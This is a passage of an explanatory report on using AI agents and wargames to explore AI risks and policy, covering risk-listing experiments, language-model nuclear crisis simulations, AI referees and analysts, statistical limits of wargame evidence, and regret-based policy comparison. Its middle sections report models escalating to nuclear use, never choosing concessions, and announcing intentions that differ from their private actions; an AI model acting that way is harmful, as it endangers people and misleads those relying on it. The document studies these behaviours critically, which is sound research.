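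The researchers ran the wheel 30 times for each of four AI uses: a chatbot companion, a toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for arranging assisted dying. Depending on the use, an average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, which reduced to between 27 and 47 distinct risks.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 lay people filled in the same kind of wheel, some of them with AI help. Two other expert panels then rated the risks without knowing their source. Among other things, the panels judged whether each risk was systemic, meaning it could spread widely through society.

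| Who proposed the risks | Risks per AI use | Share rated systemic |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 27–47 in an average run | 93% |
| People alone | 7–17 from experts, 14–20 from lay people | 12–43%, with one group at 100% |
| People with AI help | 23–32 from experts, 13–23 from lay people | 43–63% |

The raters considered the people's risks less original but more likely and more severe.

The agents' lead is probably smaller than it looks. A model had already removed duplicates from the published list of 21 chatbot risks, but the list still contains at least three versions of the idea that worsening mental health will burden health services. The agents also used words such as "globally" and "widespread", which make almost any risk sound systemic. An editor could test for this by rewriting every risk in the same plain style before anyone rates it.

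Repeating the exercise does not fill its gaps. The number of new risks levelled off after about 20 runs, which suggests that this model had little more to offer with these instructions, but the list was still incomplete and contained no environmental risks. The researchers interviewed seven specialists, who added 19 risks, including electronic waste from discarded toys and the possibility that a child tells the toy about abuse and no adult ever finds out. The specialists also rejected some of the listed risks. One objected to including data breaches because they can happen with any AI system. But several said that starting from a list was easier than starting from a blank page, and one found risks on it that they had never thought of.

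A planning team should therefore write its own list before it looks at the agents' list, so that the agents' ideas don't limit its own. Comparing the two lists then gives a rough measure of what the agents miss. If the team finds 12 risks and the agents' list includes nine of them, the agents have missed a quarter of the risks the team found.

The same precaution applies to scenarios. A model could judge the 90 pairs of conditions in the testing institute's morphological table within minutes, and a second model could check its answers. But two models may agree because they learned from similar texts. When Fröhling and colleagues had three models sort 75 consequences, the models agreed with one another more closely than three of the researchers did. More importantly, the models also matched the researchers' majority view well. A team could judge 20 of the pairs itself and let the models judge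 the rest only if their answers on those 20 are close to the team's.

### Crises that models play

Early experiments with model players caused alarm. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several language models in charge of countries in simplified conflicts and found a tendency to escalate. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary of their results in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, could be swayed by small changes in how the scenario was framed, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models are now several generations old, but the comparison with people is still worth copying.

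Payne, who works at King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.
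4. The program carried out both sides' actions at the same time. Occasionally it replaced one with a more aggressive action, to represent an accident, and told only the side responsible.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers that Payne used to rank them. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table gives the share of those 14 in which the model reached each level.

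| Model | Nuclear threats or displays | Tactical (battlefield) nuclear use | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 14% |

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of Payne's simulations. This is compatible with the lower figures in the table, which count sides instead of games. Tactical weapons were used by 32 of the 42 sides, so at least one side could have used them in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 percent of games, so a 95 percent figure quoted in a briefing could refer to either measure.

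The counts include accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the program replaced an already extreme choice with the maximum. But accidents cannot explain why no model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear actions.

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the scenarios were extreme, often with a regime facing a first strike or annihilation, and that Payne did not use the companies' most capable models.

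### Why League and Dawson's players found a way out

League and Dawson also had models play a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, which had a long-standing border dispute. They ran three versions, a few times each:

- Both sides set their own aims. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations.
- Red also received tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
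- League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons.

Even a few runs can reveal a difference from Payne's games. Suppose each version had three runs, giving six games without nuclear use before Red received its goal. If the true rate of nuclear use were 95 percent, the chance of six such games in a row would be about one in 64 million. But with a true rate of 39 percent, it would happen one time in twenty, so the runs cannot show that models without a set goal are reliably peaceful.

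League and Dawson name two differences that could explain the gap. Their players had no set goal in the first two versions, and they wrote their moves freely, while Payne's players chose from a menu. A menu puts nuclear options in front of the player every turn. It also excludes any compromise that the designer didn't think of, such as joint patrols of the disputed border. The two experiments cover only part of the ground:

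| | Players write their own moves | Players choose from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| **No set goal** | League and Dawson's first two versions: no nuclear use | Not tried in either experiment |
| **Explicit goal** | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use | Closest to Payne's games: frequent nuclear use |

The left-hand column suggests that a goal can be enough without a menu. Testing whether a menu can be enough without a goal requires running the missing combination. Those games could not simply be added to the existing results, because Payne's games also had accidents, different scenarios and, in 12 cases, a deadline. All four combinations would need to be run with the same crisis and the same models, with accidents switched off.

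Running 50 games per combination with each of three models takes 600 games. Fifty games are enough to estimate a rate near one half to within about 14 percentage points. If nuclear use is common only in the bottom row, the goal explains it. If it is common only in the right-hand column, the menu explains it. If it appears only at the bottom right, it requires both. Running every combination with and without a deadline would double the total to 1,200 games, which is practical with models but not with human players.

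The experiment would also help resolve a wider dispute about why models escalate. In an earlier essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blamed the models' training texts, which contain many arguments for escalation and relatively few for restraint. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives, rather than the model's disposition, cause the escalation, though they acknowledge that they did too few runs to settle the question.

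Payne's results suggest that a model's disposition and the scenario both matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons on only one of the six sides it played without a deadline, but on all eight it played with one, so its disposition cannot be the whole explanation. The models also differed widely from one another in games without a deadline. On Payne's scale, where tactical use begins at 450, the median peak in those games was 175 for GPT-5.2 and about 850 for Claude. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

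Researchers could test the training explanation directly by taking a model that anyone can download, training one copy further on accounts of crises that ended peacefully, and running both that copy and the original through the four combinations. They should also give the explicit goal to human players. If people told to settle the dispute on their own terms escalate as often as the models do, the goal is dangerous for people to pursue as well as for models.

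How a government should interpret these results depends on why it is using model players. Panda and Reddie argue that games played entirely by models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight. League and Dawson agree, but they expect AI to advise real decision-makers, so they consider its behaviour worth studying in its own right. Giving the models an explicit goal makes the game more realistic for that purpose, because officials would presumably give an AI adviser one. But a government that wants to predict a foreign minister's decisions needs evidence that the models behave like foreign ministers, and neither experiment included human players.

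### Ruling on players' actions

Human referees can handle any action a player invents, but they are slow. Snow Globe, a system described in an article from the CIA (2025), uses language models to help design, play, adjudicate and analyse open-ended games. It can respond to any move players make and add unexpected events. Earlier games with strict rules and laborious adjudication had produced mixed results at the US Army War College. According to War Room, the college's online magazine, a few seminars in the 2026 academic year tried a simpler tabletop format in which language models helped write detailed responses to the students' moves.

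An implausible ruling may start a useful argument in a classroom, but in a game meant to inform policy it may end up in the report as a finding. League and Dawson warn that models invent facts, particularly in long sessions, and have trouble with long-term memory, yet their output sounds confident throughout. A model referee might fail to account for the army turning inspectors away on Saturday, and rule on Monday that they have found a hidden data centre. To guard against this, the facilitator can keep a short list of established facts and give it to the model before every ruling.

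Models' answers also depend on how people phrase the question. The facilitator could test this with the inspection agreement between the American and Chinese teams, which a human referee gave a 40 percent chance. A model would get the same arguments 20 times, with only their order and wording changed. If its estimates stay between 35 and 45 percent, the phrasing hardly matters. If they range from 20 to 70 percent, a player could gain more from phrasing an argument well than from having a good one. Consistent estimates could still be wrong, so the facilitator should announce the odds and let the players object, as with a human referee.

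A model acting as referee should estimate the odds but leave the outcome to a die roll, because it might otherwise pick the most likely result every time. Using different models as player and referee is also wise, because a referee that makes the same error as a player about, say, how easily armies can hide computers will not correct it.

### Analysing the record

The US Naval War College tested AI analysis in Global 21, the biggest wargame in its history, with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe how analysts uploaded several kinds of game data into MAGE, an AI system developed by the Air Force Wargaming Institute. MAGE helped to identify findings on the game's research questions during play. Analysts who read these findings first might have looked mainly for evidence to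 support them, so they kept MAGE's findings separate from their own and compared the two sets afterwards.

Compton and colleagues conclude that such tools are improving but cannot yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools struggled to recognise which individual decisions mattered and to combine information from different sources. In the Friday game, for example, the director's request for a delay might appear in the notes and the rival's planned release only in the chief executive's briefing sheet. A tool that summarised the two documents separately would miss the connection.

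This conclusion applies to the tools available on the college's secure network. A ministry that has to keep its records on such a network should test the models it can use there, since they may not be the latest. It also should not count on needing fewer staff, because the simulation and AI tools in Global 21 required more people, expertise, computers and floor space.

The US Air Force introduced another AI platform, WarMatrix, at a wargame that ended in March 2026. According to *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026), the platform speeds up analysis and records key decisions with the evidence for them. These records should make mistakes easier to find, because a reader can trace a conclusion back to the moment in the game that supports it.

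A sponsor can quantify the comparison that the Naval War College made. If the analysts list 20 important decisions and the tool lists 25, with 14 in common, the tool has found 70 percent of what the analysts found. Someone then has to check the tool's other 11 against the notes, because some will be mistakes and others may be decisions that tired analysts overlooked.

Reviewing the tool's output, as RAND's researchers did for their economic games, can catch invented findings but is less likely to catch missing ones. To catch missing findings, somebody has to read at least a sample of the notes before seeing the summary.

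### A checking procedure

Suppose the institute wants to know whether a legal right to delay a release would change what its director does on the Friday night. It has models play the game 500 times with the right and 500 times without it. League and Dawson compare such repetition to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes the reading very precise but still wrong. The institute could check for this kind of bias in four steps.

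1. **Fix the model version.** Record the exact version, the date and the settings that control randomness, and start every run in a new session so that nothing carries over from the last one. Companies change and withdraw the models they host, so at least one of the models should be one that the institute can download and keep. When a new version comes out, run the games again before applying the old result to it.
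2. **Vary the wording.** Write several briefings that mean the same thing, and change the order of any listed options. Suppose the director delays the release in 85 percent of games with the legal right and in 60 percent without it. If the difference appears under nearly every wording, it probably comes from the right. If it appears under only one, it probably comes from the wording. Then change the things that ought to matter, such as the director's goal or the deadline, one at a time.
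3. **Run human controls.** Give people the same briefings, options and time limits, both with the legal right and without it. Ten human games of each kind are too few for an exact percentage, but they may show whether a large effect points in the same direction. Where people and models disagree, the institute should not use the models to predict what officials would do. If the real director would have an AI adviser, some of the human players should have one too.
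4. **Publish the prompts.** A prompt is the text that a model receives, including its role, its goal and any menu of actions. Release the prompts with the rules and the full record of every run, including those that the team discarded. Payne put his code and results online, and Fröhling and colleagues released their system and its lists of risks. If the scenario is secret, an outside reviewer with clearance can repeat the runs instead. In League and Dawson's games, the change that led to nuclear use was an instruction to one side, which a reader who saw only the results would never have known about.

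## Judging how far the results can be trusted

Suppose the report on the institute's Friday game concludes that "a legal right to delay a release is essential". The conclusion could mean that the players now understand why the right matters, that somebody thought of a workable form for it, that it changes what directors do, or that a director without it will probably allow the release of a dangerous model. One evening of play could well produce a workable form for the right, but it couldn't show that the right changes what directors do, because nobody played without it.

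### Four claims and the evidence for each

| The claim | What would support it | Is one game enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Players learned something | The same questions before the game and some months later, ideally also put to people who only read a briefing | Only for those players |
| Somebody found a new option | A record of the idea, a search for earlier versions, and an expert's opinion that it could work | Yes |
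| One thing causes another | Many plays that differ in a single condition, with chance deciding who gets which version | No |
| An outcome is likely | Comparable real cases, or a record of correct predictions by the same method | No |

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, only one of the four groups pointed out that the hostile AI agents had probably compromised the networks needed for the response. Whether the point is sound doesn't depend on how many groups made it, and an engineer can check it directly.

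Showing that players learned something from a game is harder than it looks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Intelligence Rising can change players' beliefs a great deal, but they describe this as the facilitators' impression and leave measurement to a separate study with surveys and interviews. Players can also learn something false. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly so that players would conclude that progress might be quicker than they had thought. Real progress then turned out closer to the game's pace than the designers had foreseen, so the lesson was sound, but a questionnaire would have recorded the same change in belief if the lesson had been wrong.

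### What four games out of four can show

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted the United States to set up a back channel to China in advance. If only 47 percent of all similar groups wanted this, the chance that four groups picked at random would all want it is about 5 percent (0.47⁴), the usual cut-off for ruling a figure out. The unanimous result therefore doesn't rule out a true share as low as 47 percent, which is less than half.

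If six games all give the same result, the lower limit rises to 61 percent. It rises to 74 percent with ten such games and 86 percent with twenty, but reaching 95 percent takes 59.

Comparisons need even more games. Suppose the institute plays the Friday game four times with the legal right and four times without it. The director delays the release in all four games with the right and in two of those without. If the right made no difference and six of the eight directors were going to delay anyway, four of those six would end up in the first group by chance 21 percent of the time. A split of four against none would be much stronger evidence, since it would happen by chance only once in 70 times.

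All these figures assume that the games are independent, like coin tosses, but they rarely are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in Intelligence Rising ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. If the choice had come up in 43 independent games, the true rate of delay could hardly be above 7 percent. But only three people ran those games. If the answer depended entirely on how each facilitator put the question, there are in effect only three independent observations, and the rate could be as high as 63 percent.

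The truth presumably lies between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of games per facilitator and ρ measures how alike one facilitator's games are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With m at 14, even a modest ρ of 0.2, which is a guess, makes the 43 games equivalent to only about 12 independent ones, and the limit is then 22 percent.

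A shared script is a worse problem, because the formula can't correct for it. Every Robot Insurgency group heard the same briefing about the same attack. Forty more groups would show more precisely how people respond to that briefing, but not how they would respond to a different one.

### Guests, designers, stakes and genre

The choice of players can bias a result in either direction. In at least 25 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care about AI risk. One would expect such players to delay a dangerous system more readily than ordinary executives would, but none did. This selection strengthens the finding, although the rules rewarded the team that deployed first.

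In another case it weakens the finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that players portrayed China as at least as diligent about AI safety as the United States. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. Their portrayal is therefore poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do, though it is good evidence of how educated Westerners imagine that government.

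When the same people design a game, run it and write the report, their expectations can affect the result at each stage. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising also regularly exchanged lessons from their games, so their agreement about what usually happened is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. A sponsor can reduce this problem cheaply by giving the notes to an analyst who doesn't know what the designers hope to find.

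The lack of real stakes is harder to fix. A player who orders a nuclear strike doesn't have to live with the consequences. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, argue that consequences in a game matter only as much as the players care about its outcome, and that bored players may choose at random. League and Dawson add, in War on the Rocks, that games bias players strongly towards action. Officials who have set aside an afternoon for a crisis game don't want to spend it waiting for more information, even though waiting may often be the right choice.

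One remedy for careless play is to let players win or lose. Andrew Reddie argues for this in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game* (2019), contrasting games with surveys, whose respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. But the incentive to win also distorts how people play. In SIGNAL, an online game about nuclear escalation that Reddie helped to develop, players know which round is the last, so they can attack in it without fear of retaliation. The researchers therefore analyse the results with and without the final round.

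Players also do what they think people do in this sort of story. While developing SIGNAL, Reddie and colleagues found that players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though the map had no such labels. A game about AI has stronger associations, since many players will have seen films about machines that rebel or read *AI 2027*. Before the game, a facilitator can ask everyone to write down how they expect it to end. If most games end as players expected, the results may reflect those expectations rather than the effects of the players' decisions.

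### Changing one condition and repeating

Experimental wargames address some of these problems by using the method of a drug trial. Designers write two or more versions of a game that differ in one respect, assign players to them at random, and run each version many times. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends wargames to political scientists for studying rare events, and notes that scholars have had little guidance on using them.

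The most instructive example concerns cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on one game played by 580 people in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of an invented nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour was seizing a border region. In a second crisis, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Teams could choose from 16 kinds of action and explained their plans in writing.

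Chance decided which of four versions a team received. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could probably disable the neighbour's nuclear launches. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The others had both problems at once, or neither. Nobody used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. The results for the second were as follows:

| | Neighbour cannot disable the team's weapons | Neighbour can disable them |
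|---|---|---|
| **Team has the cyber weapon** | 21% used nuclear weapons | 11% |
| **Team does not have it** | 0% | 0% |

In the game, players with a vulnerable arsenal often said that it had made them more cautious. Many strategists had expected that a state afraid of losing its weapons would fire them first. The teams with a cyber weapon became bolder, and many combined it with air strikes or commando raids on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

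If about 28 teams played each version, the percentages amount to roughly six teams and three. If the cyber weapon had no real effect, the probability that all nine would be among the teams that had it would be less than 1 in 500. But chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three nearly half the time. It is therefore reasonable to accept that the weapon mattered, though the results are too weak to judge whether the team's own vulnerability reduced its effect.

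The experiment has limits that adding more teams would not remove. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a cyber weapon more effective than any state is likely to have. The neighbour followed a script, so no team faced an opponent who could respond. About 30 percent of the teams without the weapon still included one in their plans for the second crisis, because they already believed that cyberattacks work and random assignment could not change that belief.

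Other experiments have found less clear effects. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL to test whether smaller or more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Three players compete for territory and resources, and two of them have nuclear weapons. Those two had only large weapons in 209 games, and had the specialised ones as well in another 216. The odds of nuclear use were 2 percent higher with the extra weapons, or 24 percent higher with the last round left out, but neither difference was statistically significant. By the usual calculation, the first result is compatible with anything from a fall of a third in the odds to a rise of more than half, so even 425 games could not rule out an effect large enough to matter to a defence minister.

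Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey with similar scenarios, and there the specialised weapons did make nuclear use significantly more likely. The choice of method can therefore change the answer, and there have been no real nuclear crises of this kind to test which method is right.

The two nuclear games differ even more in their overall results. Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of SIGNAL games, but 9 percent of teams did so in the second crisis of Schneider and colleagues' game. SIGNAL's players were mostly volunteers and paid online workers competing for points, while Schneider and colleagues' players worked in cabinets, often made up of senior professionals, and had to persuade one another. One player who wanted to use the arsenal reported being "overruled and impeached." Neither percentage is an estimate of what real leaders would do. An experimental game can measure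 how much one condition changes the results under its own rules, but the baseline rate depends heavily on those rules and the players.

A wargame can find no significant effect because it had too few teams to detect one. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams of security experts advise the American president in a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The researchers varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew. Neither significantly changed the teams' choices, though China's behaviour in the second half of the game did. But with about 24 teams in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a change in a yes-or-no choice only if the change is at least around 40 percentage points, so the weapon's accuracy might have had a large effect that the experiment missed.

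Such experiments remain uncommon. League and Dawson write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed lack adequate significance tests, allowance for bias or enough control games. The testing institute would do better to concentrate on one comparison. It would learn more about the legal right to delay by playing two versions of a two-hour game 20 times each than by playing 40 different scenarios.

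### Controlled studies of scenario planning

Scenario planning is older and far more widely used than experimental wargaming, but researchers have tested it less. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments in the literature on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all with students. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* likewise calls the evidence "almost nonexistent" and the few results conflicting.

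Two of the three experiments concern overconfidence. In 1993 Schoemaker asked business students to estimate ranges for figures such as a company's market share. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure of themselves, but there was no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek did use one in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996). Their psychology students forecast such things as the world's population over five decades, and those who had read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who hadn't. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because a person who has thought through several futures could reasonably give a wider range and still feel surer that they understood the problem.

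The third experiment is more encouraging. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 management students and found that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions.

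Phadnis and colleagues then ran workshops in which professional transport planners judged whether an American agency should invest in particular roads, railways and ports over 30 years. The planners studied one scenario in depth, then heard how the investments fared in the others, and answered the same questions at each stage. In one workshop 55 percent of judgements changed, and in another 70 percent did, but average confidence hardly moved (from 0.811 to 0.814 in the second). The planners came to favour an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had studied, and less if it did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they preferred more flexible forms of investment.

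The agencies wanted everybody's advice, so these workshops had no control group either. Some answers may have changed because people spent a day discussing the subject with colleagues, and some would have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice.

If people's judgements depend on the scenario they are given, whoever chooses the scenario has a lot of influence over those judgements, and so does whoever chooses the background reading. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers and postgraduates first saw real but one-sided material about the business world. The material greatly changed how they saw the future and what scenarios they wrote. A ministry that sends workshop participants a pack of articles about an AI race should therefore expect them to write scenarios about one.

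In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that when experts broke the future down into many specific scenarios, the probabilities they gave to the separate possibilities added up to more than 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were particularly prone to this because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

An official might put the chance that the institute loses access to the strongest models at 30 percent. If asked separately about losing access through a court ruling, a change of government, a dispute with Washington, a developer's move abroad or a secret project, the same official might give each 12 percent, for a total of 60 percent if no two happen together. The total is twice the first estimate only because the official has pictured five ways of losing access and no ways of keeping it.

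Schoemaker thought scenarios might help because they use one bias to partly correct another. People are too sure of the future they expect, and a detailed story makes a neglected future seem likelier than it is. This is a reasonable way to get a planning team to consider other futures, but a bad way to estimate probabilities. The institute should collect probabilities before anyone reads the scenarios, or have participants divide 100 points among all the possibilities, including "none of these".

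### Preparation instead of accuracy

Practitioners often reply that such criticism misses the purpose, which is preparation rather than prediction. A fire drill, for example, is useful even if the building never burns. Sarma and colleagues take this view of AGI forecasts and define success as being ready to respond well across a range of futures. In their experience, plans for harder scenarios often serve well in easier ones too.

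The reply is right about what a scenario is for, but it also makes a factual claim, that exercises prepare people, which a sponsor can test. The institute could let half of its duty officers play the Friday game, wait three months, and then surprise all of them with a different emergency, such as a stolen model instead of a dangerous release. The game prepared the players if they find the person with authority in 40 minutes while the others take three hours, but not if both groups take three hours. Fire drills are useful because buildings share features, such as stairs and exits, that matter in nearly every fire. The test would show whether AI emergencies have enough in common for practice to help in the same way.

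Accuracy also matters when money is short. An institute that has five scenarios but can afford only two emergency plans can't choose sensibly between them without some view of which scenarios are likelier or worse. The transport workshops support both sides of this argument. The experts preferred flexible investments, as advocates of preparation would hope. But they also came to favor investments that did well in the scenario they had studied, so an implausible scenario could have led them to support a useless port.

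### Could playing a race help to start one?

A forecast about AI can influence the outcome it predicts. For example, a government that reads about an AI race may decide to join it. Social scientists call this reflexivity, and Sarma and colleagues count it among the limits of AGI forecasting. Games could have a stronger effect than reports, because players feel what it is like to fall behind.

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues shows when this would matter. In the coordination game, where acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by 2, accelerating leaves a country 1.2 better off if its rival also accelerates and 0.8 worse off if its rival holds back. A government should therefore accelerate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 40 percent. If an afternoon spent playing out the race raises a minister's estimate from 30 to 50 percent, it changes the policy.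 If the rival's ministers play a similar game and their estimate rises in the same way, both countries will accelerate, as each expected the other to. In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other, so playing out the race doesn't change the policy.

Some evidence suggests that games change the people who spend time with them. After four years of running Intelligence Rising, its facilitators were much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese lead if a treaty protected the autonomy of Western states. But real AI also advanced rapidly over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the game.

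Imagined disasters can also make governments more careful. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager hacks into an American nuclear command system and nearly starts a war. Schneider and colleagues write that the film led Ronald Reagan to order a review of digital weaknesses in the real system, and a directive on computer security followed in 1984.

Rivals may also watch these exercises. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, each side in the Cold War observed the other's nuclear exercises but misread its capabilities and intentions. A Chinese analyst who reads that American players wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI system may be alarmed, even knowing that it was an exercise.

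None of this shows that AI games have made a race more likely. A sponsor could test this by asking officials, before and after an AI game, how likely they think a rival is to accelerate, and asking the same of officials who play a game about something else. Meanwhile, a prudent sponsor would have the officials who play the AI game also play a version that starts from a working agreement.

### How little one emergency would prove

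Another check would be to compare a game's findings with real events, though one event can't settle much. In Robot Insurgency, players who didn't know whether more attacks would follow favoured precautions that were themselves disruptive. Suppose researchers found critical flaws in software that most websites use, and word leaked out before the repairs were ready. If several big organisations then limited access to their own sites because they feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs, that would lend the game's finding some support.

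If some big organisations restricted their sites in such an emergency, that would fit the finding but add very little support for it. Suppose a reader thought it as likely as not that the finding holds outside the game. If it does, there might be a 90 percent chance of seeing such restrictions. If it doesn't, the chance might still be 75 percent, since cautious engineers often restrict sites anyway. Seeing it happen should then raise the reader's confidence from 50 percent to about 55. The people involved would also be running websites rather than advising a president after 26 deaths. And somebody looking for a case that fits the finding can usually find one.

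An emergency in which the feared attacks never come could be useful for showing what the game left out. RAND's scenario opens after an attack has killed people, so its players never face an alarm that may come to nothing. An institute that learned about emergencies only from such games would get no practice in deciding when to stand down. It should list real alarms, including those where nothing happened, before it concludes anything about how they usually end.

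### Questions to ask of any report

- Does each finding concern what players learned, an idea they had, a cause, or a likelihood? Is the evidence of the right kind?
- How many times did the designers run the exercise, and with how many different facilitators, briefings and groups of players?
- What happened in the games without the condition that the report credits with the result?
- Who was missing from the room, and would their presence have made the result stronger or weaker?
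- What did the rules reward, and what had the designers settled before play began?
- What did the players believe beforehand, and what had they just read?
- Has anyone outside the design team read the notes?
- If the report gives probabilities, did people estimate them before or after hearing the story, and do the alternatives add up to 100 percent?
- If the report finds no effect, how large an effect could the exercise have missed?
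- What result would have led the authors to recommend the opposite?

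## Comparing policy options across the futures

Once a government has a set of futures it can trust enough to use, it still has to choose a policy. The usual approach is stress-testing, which means working out how each proposed policy would fare in each future, including those its supporters consider unlikely. A team can do it in five steps:

1. State the options as things a government could enact. "Stronger oversight" is too vague to test, but "a law requiring a licence to release the largest models" isn't.
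2. Score each option in each future.
3. Find the futures in which each option fails.
4. Repair the most promising options and score them again.
5. Decide what to do now, what to prepare and what to watch.

### Three policies in four futures

Suppose a government is considering a reporting duty that would make developers disclose their strongest models and their own test results. It could add a public testing institute or require a licence before any release. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (disastrous) to 100 (ideal).

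| | Plateau | Steady progress | Fast progress by a few firms | Fast progress with open release | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting duty** | 90 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 47.5 |
| **Reporting plus public testing** | 70 | 75 | 55 | 45 | 61.25 |
| **Licensing** | 40 | 70 | 95 | 50 | 63.75 |

The team can justify a score by testing the policy against a written storyline. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, progress resumes and a fictional company, OmniAI, finds that its new model can uncover obscure software flaws. OmniAI publishes the model anyway, with safeguards designed to resist tampering. In December 2027 a research group removes the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments ban publishing such models months later, after copies have already spread widely.

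Under a reporting duty, officials would have read about the software flaws before the release but would have had no power to act. A testing institute might have discovered that the safeguards could be removed and asked OmniAI to wait. A licensing office could have refused the release, though a developer in another country might soon have published something similar. These differences roughly explain the scores of 10, 45 and 50 in the last column.

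Licensing has the best average score, but a different policy comes out ahead when they are compared by regret. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. In the plateau, licensing scores 40 and the best policy, the reporting duty, scores 90, so licensing has a regret of 50.

| Regret | Plateau | Steady progress | Few firms | Open release | Maximum |
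|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting duty** | 0 | 5 | 75 | 40 | 75 |
| **Reporting plus public testing** | 20 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| **Licensing** | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A government that wants to limit its worst mistake would choose public testing, which has the lowest maximum regret.

### What the choice depends on

The average gives the four futures equal probability. If the plateau's probability changes and the other three futures share the rest equally, licensing has the highest expected score when the plateau's probability is below about 31 percent, public testing when it is between about 31 and 56 percent, and the reporting duty when it is higher. Officials who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 31 percent.

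The average also depends on how the team divided the futures. Suppose the team splits the plateau future into two, one caused by technical limits and the other by a lack of investment, with the same scores in both. The average over five futures is now 63 for public testing and 59 for licensing, so the winner changes even though the team has learned nothing new about AI.

Maximum regret avoids that problem, but whoever chooses the options in the table can change the result by adding or removing a losing one. For example, the reporting duty loses under both rules, so a team might drop it to simplify the table. The best score in the plateau then falls from 90 to 70, and licensing's maximum regret falls from 50 to 30, which beats public testing's 40. A team should check its conclusion against both a different list of futures and a different list of options.

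### Repairing the failures

If the team counts any score below 50 as a failure, the reporting duty fails in both fast futures, public testing fails if models are released openly, and licensing fails in the plateau, where firms bear its costs and there is little danger to prevent. Supporters of licensing could exempt small developers and let the law lapse after three years unless parliament renews it. If that raised the plateau score to 55 without lowering the others, licensing's maximum regret would be 35 and it would rank first under both rules.

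Another repair is to combine the options, so that the government builds the testing institute now and passes a licensing law that stays dormant until a minister activates it. Suppose this scores 68, 73, 85 and 47 across the four futures if the minister acts in time. The average is then 68.25 and the maximum regret only 22. If the minister does not act in time in the two fast futures, the last two scores fall to 53 and 43, the average falls to 59.25, and the maximum regret rises to 42.

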